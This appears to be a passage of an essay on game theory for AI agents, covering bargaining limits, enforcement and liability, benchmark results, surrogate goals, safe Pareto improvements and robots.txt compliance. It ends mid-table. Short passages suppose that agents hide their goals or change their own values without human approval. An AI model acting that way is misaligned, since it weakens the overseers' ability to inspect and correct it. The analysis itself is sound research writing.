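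Column could tell Row its costs, but Row would have no reason to believe a claim that they were low, because a Column with high costs would gain $15 by persuading Row of the same thing. Fearon proves a more general version, in which free announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

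An act that requires sacrifice can be more convincing, because a party that is unwilling to fight may not want to make that sacrifice. However, the acts that best demonstrate willingness to fight, such as mobilising troops, also make a fight more likely.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design addresses private information by setting rules and payments under which agents gain by revealing what they know. Suppose two agents want the same hour on a shared computer. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the hour but pays the lower bid. An agent that values the hour at 8 does best by bidding 8. Bidding higher changes the result only if the rival bid more than 8, in which case the agent would pay more than the hour is worth to it. Bidding lower risks losing an hour it could have had for less than 8.

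The revelation principle lets a designer find the limits of what any rules can achieve by examining only rules under which honesty is an equilibrium. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator can produce the same results by asking each agent for its true value in confidence, working out what that agent would have done in the original game, and doing it on the agent's behalf. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, because an agent that could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game.

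In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) used this principle to prove that no set of rules can secure every worthwhile trade between one seller and one buyer if both are free to refuse and no outsider adds money. The result applies when each knows only its own value for the good and the ranges of possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile.

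A scheme in which a sponsor covers the shortfall helps to explain why. The buyer pays the cost that the seller reports, and the seller receives the value that the buyer reports. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both report honestly. But each then receives the whole gain from the trade, so the sponsor has to pay an amount equal to that gain. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, the general reason is that the gains from trade cannot cover what both sides must receive in return for honesty.

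### One buyer and one seller

Suppose the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trade is worthwhile when *v* is above *c*, and the gain is *d* = *v* − *c*. Gains of size *d* occur with density 1 − *d*, so if every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.

In a split-the-difference auction, each side names a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two prices. Honest prices are not an equilibrium. Against an honest seller, a buyer who values the item at 0.6 gains 0.09 on average by bidding 0.6, but 0.12 by bidding 0.4. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more than its cost.

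Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with cost *c* asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.7, the ask is 0.45 and the bid is 0.55, so they trade at 0.50. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the ask is about 0.52 and the bid about 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 0.2.

In this equilibrium, a trade takes place only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. Integrating *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1 gives an average gain of 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the full amount. Only 9 in 16 worthwhile trades take place, but the lost trades are those with the smallest gains.

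| Rule | When they trade | Average total gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | *v* is above *c* | 0.167 | 100% |
| Split-the-difference auction | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 0.141 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* is below 1/2 and *v* is above it | 0.125 | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 | 0.083 | 50% |

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, with these values, no equilibrium of a voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game has an expected gain from trade above 9/64. This limit still applies if the agents use a shared vocabulary, a standard offer form or a hundred rounds of messages, because each of these only produces another bargaining game. A subsidy could remove the loss, but it would have to average at least 1/6, which is the entire gain available from trade.

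The last row of the table matters if a platform controls how agents trade. The broker buys at a low price and sells at a higher one, which prevents some trades that would have happened in the auction, and it keeps half of the gain from the trades that remain. A platform that could set good rules may still prefer rules that benefit itself.

### Where the limit does not apply

The loss depends on several conditions, some of which agents or their owners can change. One is that the parties must be uncertain whether trade would produce a gain (Figueroa, 2026, *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*). If the buyer's value is certain to be above 10 and the seller's cost is certain to be below 10, a fixed price of 10 lets every trade go through.

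Competition also limits how much traders misstate their values. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies a market with *m* traders on each side. It shows that the largest misstatement shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m*, because a trader that asks for too much loses the sale to a competitor. An agent with many possible partners therefore needs a clever mechanism less than an agent with only one.

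An authority can remove the loss by making participation compulsory. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed rules that secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but some traders expect to lose by taking part. A company that runs both agents could impose such rules, which two independent companies might refuse. The loss therefore depends on each side's right to walk away as well as on private information.

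The limit also assumes that traders play an equilibrium. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, Crawford (2015) studied traders who instead use simple, inaccurate models of each other. Those who are too optimistic about the other side's offers bid too aggressively and lose more trades, while those who are too pessimistic bid less aggressively and can do better than the equilibrium. AI agents trained to name honest prices could also do better, but an owner that secretly retrained its buyer to bid less would profit. In the example above, this raised the buyer's average gain by a third.

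The failed sale between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 looks like a case of this loss, because the possible gain was small compared with the seller's asking prices. But an incentive to misstate values does not by itself explain why the seller rejected a final offer above its cost.

### When a promise needs a sheriff

Even parties that know everything about each other can fail to cooperate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

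The same problem can arise in the $100 dispute. Suppose a party that attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. After the $20 cost, a surprise attack is worth $55. No split of $100 can give both sides at least $55, so at least one side always has a reason to attack. Yet an even split would leave both better off than a fight in which they attack together. A sheriff who was certain to fine the attacker more than $5 would make the even split stable.

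Repetition helped language models cooperate in CoopEval, but it does not solve the gunslingers' problem, because a player who loses once may be dead and unable to punish his opponent in the next round.

Fearon contrasts this with a case where neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent, but each would attack if it expected the other to. That is a Stag Hunt, and he thinks two states could easily solve it by communicating. His comparison supports matching the remedy to the failure, but an observer who knows only that two armed parties would both prefer peace cannot tell which remedy they need. The observer also has to know what each would gain by attacking an opponent that keeps its word.

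Changes in power create another commitment problem. A party that will be stronger tomorrow cannot easily promise not to demand more then. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for further concessions. AI agents could face a similar problem if one has to hand over data or access that would strengthen the other in their next negotiation.

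### What an enforcer needs

Outside enforcement changes an agent's payoffs by penalizing breaches. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine that is certain has to be more than 1 to deter defection, as does the payment in a contract. If the enforcer catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to be more than 2, and if it catches one in ten, more than 10. An agent may still defect if its principal has less than the required fine to lose.

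Fining cooperators by mistake raises the required fine further. If the enforcer fines 90 per cent of defectors but also 10 per cent of cooperators, defecting increases the risk of a fine by only 80 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 1.25. Cooperators then lose more than 0.125 on average.

An enforcer also has to know whom to fine. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, points out that agents are not legal entities. Deleting an agent may not hurt an owner who can start another copy, so a sanction has to reach a person or company. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal identity, as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity confidential until someone has a legitimate reason to request it.

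Without such a link, one person can pose as many. Chan and colleagues cite a fraud in which someone generated music with AI and used fake accounts to stream it, taking millions of dollars from Spotify. They also recommend an ID for each running instance of an agent. An ordinary login token applies to one service and cannot connect an agent's actions across several services or the work of helpers it created.

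Monitoring is difficult because harm often occurs where the agent's developer cannot see it. If one company's agent sends a malicious instruction to another's, the first company may never see the result. When users run agents on their own computers, there may be no intermediary to monitor them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that agents report incidents involving other agents, although attackers could flood such a system with false reports.

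To attribute a breach, investigators need to connect the harm to a particular action. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, the messages it passed on, its intermediate results and the relevant context. They also advise organisations to assign accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions. Otherwise, organisations may have to search a long chain of agents afterwards for a single culprit.

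Certificates could let agents check a stranger before dealing with it, but only if the certifier checks properly. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often failed to make the checks it claimed to make. A study cited by Chan and colleagues found that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

An enforcer can also reduce what an agent gains from a breach. Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. Two users could agree to reverse a trade if an independent party found that one agent had manipulated the other. A smaller fine can deter a breach when the payment will be reversed, but leaked secrets and physical injuries cannot be undone. Users may also supervise their agents less if they expect someone else to reverse the mistakes.

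### Who is liable for an agent's acts

The law has not settled who should bear the sanction. *AI Identity* (April 2026) found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk, but it does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority someone gave it. The United States has no federal legislation on AI identity.

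Courts can still hear disputes over agents' actions because people and companies remain subject to ordinary law, and companies have already sued over agents' access to websites. It is harder to decide which person or company should pay. If an agent makes an unauthorised purchase, the user, the employer, the developer and the company that deployed the agent may each blame another. Identity binding could provide evidence that an agent entered a contract for a particular principal, and a signed payment mandate could show what the principal authorised. A court would still have to decide what that evidence meant for liability.

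Uncertain liability weakens deterrence just as poor monitoring does. A company that expects to avoid half the penalties its agent incurs has the same incentive to prevent breaches as one whose agent is caught half the time.

### What models do when a prompt describes a remedy

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios to fit six games, and each model played both sides. The main measure was how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

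| Game | Best joint outcome, with the story | Change when models saw only the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | −47 points |
| Chicken | 77% | +2 points |
| Battle of the Sexes | 47% | −23 points |
| Stag Hunt | 57% | −11 points |
| Pure coordination | 80% | +18 points |
| No conflict | 100% | −7 points |

(Battle of the Sexes has the structure of the standards game, in which both sides want to match but prefer different options. The last column covers 14 of the 15 models.)

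When the models were given only the payoffs, without a story, they almost stopped cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 98 per cent to 0. Its cooperation depended on the story, which is a reason not to rely on a model's good behaviour in place of enforcement.

Cobben and colleagues then tested five remedies on six of the models: a message, a contract, a penalty, a payment and advice from a mediator. They described each remedy in text added to the prompts. All five raised the share of best joint outcomes from a baseline of 62 per cent, by between 3 percentage points for contracts and 31 for the mediator.

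The effect depended on the game, and in Chicken two of the remedies backfired. Crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages. The contracts backfired because their text told each model that the *other* side had bound itself to swerve. A model that believes this does best by going straight, and since both models were told the same thing, they often crashed. A real contract that bound both to swerve would have prevented this.

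One-sided promises do not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma either, so the small average gain from contracts is weak evidence against contracts that bind both sides. In CoopEval, where contracts changed the scores, they did best on average.

The mediator's large gain is also hard to interpret. The mediator only recommended an action and told each model that this would best balance its organisation's interests with the stability of the wider system. In theory, defection remains the dominant strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma despite such advice. The models may have trusted the adviser or taken the text as a hint about the right answer. The experiment did not enforce any of the remedies, so it measures how models respond to descriptions of institutions more than how well those institutions work.

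### When there is no common enforcer

Rival companies in one country can usually use the same courts, but companies in different countries may not share a court, and states have no authority above them that can reliably punish a broken promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one side succeeds.

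This is a serious objection to any remedy that assumes an outside enforcer. When agents trade through a platform, the platform can partly replace a court by refusing access to agents that break its rules. But it has no such power over agents that can do business elsewhere, and as the broker example shows, its interests may differ from those of the traders.

Smart contracts can carry out some agreements without a court, but only when the software can check whether each side has done its part. For example, a program can transfer a digital payment on a certain date, but it can't check whether a builder has finished a house properly without a reliable source of information about the house.

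Parties without a common enforcer can also make cheating less attractive. Fearon's model implies that peace is easier to maintain when defenders have the advantage, because a surprise attack then gains less. A state growing stronger can give up some of its new power so that its rival has less reason to attack now. For this reason, states that gained territory in classical European diplomacy often let their rivals make compensating gains.

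Making concessions in small steps can help too. Suppose two companies want to exchange datasets, each worth 10 to the other. If one sends everything first, the other can take data worth 10 and send nothing back. If they take turns sending a tenth, a company that stops early gets at most one tenth, worth 1, without sending one back, so even a modest concern for its reputation may be enough to keep it honest. The method does not work for a single secret that is useless until complete, or for a surprise attack that the victim may not survive.

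## Surrogate goals

When nobody can stop an attacker from making a threat, a surrogate goal may still limit the damage if the attacker follows through. This is an extra goal, harmless to the principal, that an agent treats as seriously as something the principal values. The hope is that attackers will threaten the extra goal instead.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann named the idea in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. The centre then included it in its research agenda, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

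In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. If Alice refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes a useless sphere instead of killing her. People can't easily change their goals like this, but a developer might be able to build such a goal into an AI agent.

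In the earlier threat example, an attacker could spend 1 to make its victim lose 5, and demanded 3 to hold off. Suppose the victim is a company whose agent gives in 80 per cent of the time, and the attacker carries out the threat whenever the agent refuses. The company then gives the agent a surrogate goal of preventing the attacker from burning 1 of its own money, and the agent responds to a threat to burn the money exactly as it would to the original threat.

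| Average result | Attacker threatens the company | Attacker threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Company's loss | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Attacker's gain | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The company still pays 3 in four cases out of five. It avoids only the damage done when it refuses, so an agent that always gave in would gain nothing from a surrogate goal. The attacker does equally well with either threat, so has no reason to resist the change. But a commitment never to give in would hurt the attacker, who might punish the company for making it.

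### What the new goal has to satisfy

The attacker must find the new target at least as attractive as the old one. In the example, both threats cost 1 to carry out. If harming the company cost only 0.9, the attacker would average 2.22 from the original threat and go back to making it. The agent could respond by giving in to 81 per cent of the money-burning threats, which would raise the attacker's average gain from them to 2.24. This would cost the company another 0.03 on average.

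But the company may not know how much the attacker stands to lose from a threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models an attacker who privately knows how each threat would affect its reputation or how third parties would react. The company must choose between a larger concession, which deflects more threats, and a smaller one, which gives less away. If it concedes too much, extortion becomes more profitable and the company may attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

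Other people's goals can also make the old target more attractive. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on her whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob may prefer the death threat. Baumann suggests that the family's surrogate goals should overlap as their original goals do, but arranging that is itself a hard coordination problem.

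The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would threaten both. A surrogate goal that scales is safer than an all-or-nothing one, because an attacker who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

The new goal should make no difference when no one is making a threat. Platinum spheres of an exact size are rare enough that Alice would seldom waste effort on them. She could also care about the sphere only when someone uses it as a threat, but an AI agent designed this way would have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers of trade, which is difficult.

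A principal who no longer fears the threat may also be tempted to bargain harder, much as an insured driver may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in a later agenda on this family of remedies, discusses two possible requirements to guard against this. The first is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. The second, which is stricter, is that the agent demands only what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent of a resource from everyone, but would have demanded 50 per cent with that knowledge, meets only the first requirement. The centre has not settled which requirement is necessary.

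Finally, the attacker has to believe that the agent really has the new goal. If it doesn't, it will threaten the original one.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalize and formalize the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone.

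In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a delegate, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

| | Bobbesia: demand, army | Bobbesia: refrain, army | Bobbesia: demand, no army | Bobbesia: refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
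| **Aliceland: refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army gets −5 if its neighbour has one, so both delegates will raise armies. The four remaining cells, at the top left, have the structure of Chicken, with war in place of the crash. If both delegates demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3.

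The countries can instead tell their delegates to raise no armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The delegates then face the same four payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war because neither has an army, and each country gets 1 rather than −3.

| What the delegates choose | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
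|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The false payoff of −3 works like a surrogate goal. If the delegates used the true payoff of 1, demanding would be dominant for both and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to get 2 because its rival would back down would reject that change. The −3 keeps the delegates as cautious as they were when a clash meant war.

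### Why nobody has to predict the outcome

The countries may not know which of Chicken's equilibria their delegates will reach. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out in 1 game in 16, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. If the delegates would have reached an equilibrium in which one side always backs down, the instructions change nothing. More generally, they raise each country's average payoff by 4 times the chance of war without them, so they never lower it.

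An ordinary compromise doesn't have this advantage. A coin flip for the desert would be worth 1 to each country, but if each expects the other to back down, each expects 2 and neither will agree to the flip. Even a country that privately expected less could claim to expect 2 in order to get better terms.

The argument requires that the delegates ignore strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. It also requires that they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. This second assumption could fail if the delegates respond to the labels, for example because "army" makes them more cautious than "no army".

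Each country's instructions also have to depend on the other's. If Aliceland alone disarmed, Bobbesia could raise an army and get 5. Each country can therefore tell its delegate to follow the new instructions only if the other delegate has matching ones, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that can read each other can support any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided the original game gives each player at least its threat point.

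In some games, one side can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both down. The robots must also choose between two projects, and their owners prefer different ones. Robot 1's owner can rule out theft and set the robot's payoffs so that it chooses between the projects as before. Robot 2 then does best by relaxing its guard, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 whichever projects the robots choose.

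Because a safe improvement must work without a forecast, it rules out some changes that would benefit both players on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the delegates might reach payoffs of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4, with equal probability. An outcome that gives 3 to each would be better on average for both, but no safe improvement can guarantee it, because the player who would have received 4 would get less.

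### Programs that renegotiate

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, players are unwilling to assign probabilities to what their delegates will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé ask whether players who do assign these probabilities would still choose a safe improvement.

In the main example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals, who meet only if both assistants pick the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant expects the other to yield and insists on its own principal's favourite, the principals don't meet and both get 0.

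A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, the programs adopt it; otherwise, they follow the original plans. Here, both sides could insist on their favourite slots and then fall back on slot 3.

A player loses nothing by adding this renegotiation step as long as others don't bargain harder against players who are willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume others won't. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because another agent might base its demands on a crude test, such as whether its opponent renegotiates at all.

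The same approach could replace a war with a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. In the $100 dispute, where a fight costs each party $20 and either is equally likely to win, the lottery is worth $50 to each party, while a fight is worth $30. For the improvement to be safe, both must still bargain as if failing to agree would cost them $20. Otherwise they might demand more and reach fewer agreements.

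### Promises that others can check

Reading an opponent's program is a demanding requirement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. Another uses a token game, in which players first promise what they will do after each combination of announcements, then make the announcements, which have no other effect. For example, two drivers could each announce "straight" or "swerve", having promised that if both say "straight", both will swerve.

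That promise would make "straight" more tempting, because it removes the penalty for a clash. A safe version has to keep the incentives the same, which isn't always possible without further tools. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds three such tools: destroying some of one's own payoff, paying the other player, and selling a financial contract to an outsider.

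The third tool works in a version of Chicken where a crash leaves each driver with −9 and every other outcome gives the two a total of 6. The drivers promise never to crash. If both announce "straight", they avoid the crash, receive the total of 6, and pay an investor 24, which leaves each with −9. Their incentives are unchanged, but the loss is now a payment that the investor will buy the right to receive. In the equilibrium where the drivers choose at random, both say "straight" 1 time in 36, so the contract is worth about 0.67. If the investor pays that price, the drivers' average total rises from 5.33 to 6.

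This scheme requires players who can make and enforce large payments. The investor must also be unable to influence the game, and the drivers must not learn the price until they have played, since it could reveal what the investor expects them to do.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because they let players shift the gains from one to the other.

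### Surrogate goals in language models

A language model has no list of payoffs for its developer to edit. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to produce the right behaviour directly. They had GPT-4 generate scenarios with matching threats, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 101. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The model should give in equally often in both versions.

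They compared four methods on models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to the originals.
- A three-step method had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the matching ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation in a fresh conversation.
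- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

The last step uses a fresh conversation so that the model sees only an ordinary threat. A model that knows the threat is harmless to its user may be less inclined to give in.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios without threats, where the agent could stop money from burning, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed behaviour by just over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it didn't.

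In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Before testing anything else, Oesterheld and colleagues had to write detailed instructions to get varied but sensible behaviour. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

These results are good evidence that developers can give a model the required responses when its only choices are to give in or refuse. A real target might also call the police or run advertisements to counter the rumours, and the matching response to a threat to burn money is less clear. The experiment also had no attacker who could choose between the two threats, so it did not test whether a surrogate goal would deflect threats.

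### What the clash still costs

Surrogate goals make failed bargaining less harmful, but they don't make the bargain fairer or the parties' goals more alike. The attacker still wants the company's money after the company adopts a surrogate goal, and Aliceland and Bobbesia still both want the desert. In the Demand Game, a country whose delegate backs down gets 0 under either set of instructions. Surrogate goals can therefore be combined with contracts or outside enforcement that make threats less profitable.

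A surrogate goal doesn't help with miscoordination. The two drivers on a road with no rule aren't threatening each other, and giving one of them something new to protect wouldn't help the other choose a side. A safe Pareto improvement in the broad sense could help, since both could promise to keep left, but that is a convention, and the drivers would follow it without a binding promise.

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe their scheduling failure as miscoordination because each assistant plays its part in a different equilibrium. But it is conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definition, since the principals prefer different slots. If both had preferred slot 1, one message would have been enough to prevent the failure.

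### Objections and replies

Observers often judge an agent's goals by what it does, which makes it hard to convince them that an agent has a surrogate goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent that keeps avoiding death clearly values survival, whereas a well-designed surrogate goal has no visible effect until someone makes a threat. The agent could prove that it cares about the goal by spending resources on it, but that would waste some of what the goal was supposed to save, and once the agent has the goal, it also has a reason to hide it.

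Baumann replies that AI developers might make an agent's goals open to inspection, or include the surrogate goal from the start and announce it. This works only if the attacker can verify which agent it faces, which remains difficult with language models. If the attacker isn't convinced, it threatens the original goal and the agent responds as it would have without a surrogate goal, so the principal is no worse off.

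The two sides can also end up bargaining over which improvement to adopt. For the Demand Game, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a second way to avoid war that gives Aliceland the desert when both sides demand it. Aliceland would prefer this version and Bobbesia the original. If neither gives way, they risk war again.

They reply that a country can accept whichever safe improvement the other proposes and still do at least as well as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a stronger answer, in which each program names a set of acceptable outcomes and a fixed rule picks one from the overlap. Under their assumptions, each player can secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in the scheduling example. The first assistant can safely offer slot 3 as a fallback because slot 3 gives the second principal no more than agreeing to slot 1 would, so the second assistant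 has no new reason to hold out. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since found that the published program makes its fallback offer too freely, which could encourage others to bargain harder. It expects a conditional offer to solve this but has not formally confirmed it.

Oesterheld also points out that a safe improvement beats the players' default strategies but not necessarily every other strategy. An agent might do better by committing early to refuse all threats. One possible answer is to adopt the surrogate goal first and decide on other commitments afterwards, so that the agent still has something to lose from a threat when it makes those decisions.

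The last objection is that the surrogate goal may not survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently came up with a similar idea, argued that an agent that has come to care about platinum spheres has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal. The agent might also remove the goal to escape threats against it. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals. Alternatively, an agent that chooses a policy for all situations in advance could follow a policy of taking such threats seriously, without changing its goals.

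Further training could remove a surrogate goal even if the agent did not want to lose it. Oesterheld and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned responses survive later training on other tasks. Their three-step method should be less vulnerable because its instructions are outside the model, but a developer would have to check that each new model still detects and translates threats correctly.

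Developers can also cause problems by protecting an agent's goals from change too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a rule against changing values without human approval, though a sensible precaution against misaligned AI, could prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available to approve it. It suggests a narrow exception for that case. The exception would need a reliable test of what counts as a surrogate goal, or an agent could use it to justify other changes to its values.

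## When a clash of interests is treated as a coordination problem

Contracts, fines and surrogate goals all depend on something hard to get, such as the other side's consent, a court with power over both parties, or proof of which model an agent is running. A shared message format needs much less, and rival companies can adopt one without giving anything up, so people often try a standard first, even when the parties disagree about who should get what.

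A standard can fail in four ways when the real problem is a conflict. Agents may ignore it when breaking it pays. Details that look purely technical may decide who gains. Agents may use the channel it opens to lie, or to collude against others. And everyone may put off a more effective remedy while waiting for the standard to work. Robots.txt, the web's set of rules for automated visitors, worked fairly well for many years but has since run into most of these problems.

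### How robots.txt went from courtesy to dispute

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, as search engines do to build their indexes. In 1994, crawlers were overwhelming Martijn Koster's website, and he proposed that site owners post a file listing the pages crawlers should leave alone. Search engines adopted the idea, and it served as an informal standard for more than 20 years, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a position paper that defends the system as simple and mature.

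A site's robots.txt file names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. Many owners also use it to request a pause between visits. The IETF's *RFC 9309*, which made the protocol a proposed standard in 2022, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". An ordinary web server sends a page to anyone who requests it, whatever the file says, so the crawler's operator decides whether to comply.

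That was enough as long as both sides wanted roughly the same thing. Search engine operators had little use for duplicate pages and nothing to gain from crashing a site, and site owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent.

AI has changed the payoffs, but the protocol has stayed the same. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits with a summary. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, but if they did, a publisher now gets fewer readers in return for letting a crawler in.

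Suppose a publisher's archive is worth 10 to an AI company, and the company's use of it costs the publisher 3 in lost visits.

| What the company does | Company's payoff | Publisher's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the pages without paying | 10 | −3 |
| Stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Buys a licence for 6 | 4 | 3 |

A line in robots.txt changes none of these numbers, so a company that cares only about its payoff takes the pages. If the publisher can block the crawler completely, the first row disappears and the licence becomes the company's best choice. If the block works with probability *q*, taking the pages is worth 10(1 − *q*) on average, and the company will pay at most 10*q* for a licence, which is 6 when the block works 60 per cent of the time. If it works less than 30 per cent of the time, that maximum doesn't cover the publisher's loss.

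By Hammond and colleagues' definition, a conflict failure occurs here when the publisher blocks the company's crawler and the two sign no licence, since both then get 0 instead of 4 and 3. Unpaid copying is not itself a conflict failure, because no other outcome is better for the company.

### What crawlers did when asked to stay out

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obeyed the robots.txt file on a busy website at their university. They posted four versions of the file for two weeks each. The first was the site's ordinary file. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third to keep to a single folder, and the fourth to stay out altogether. The third and fourth exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

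The table shows how much of each bot's behaviour complied. For the strictest rule, this is the share of the bot's requests that were for robots.txt, which bots may always read.

| Bot | Operator promised to obey | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one folder | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
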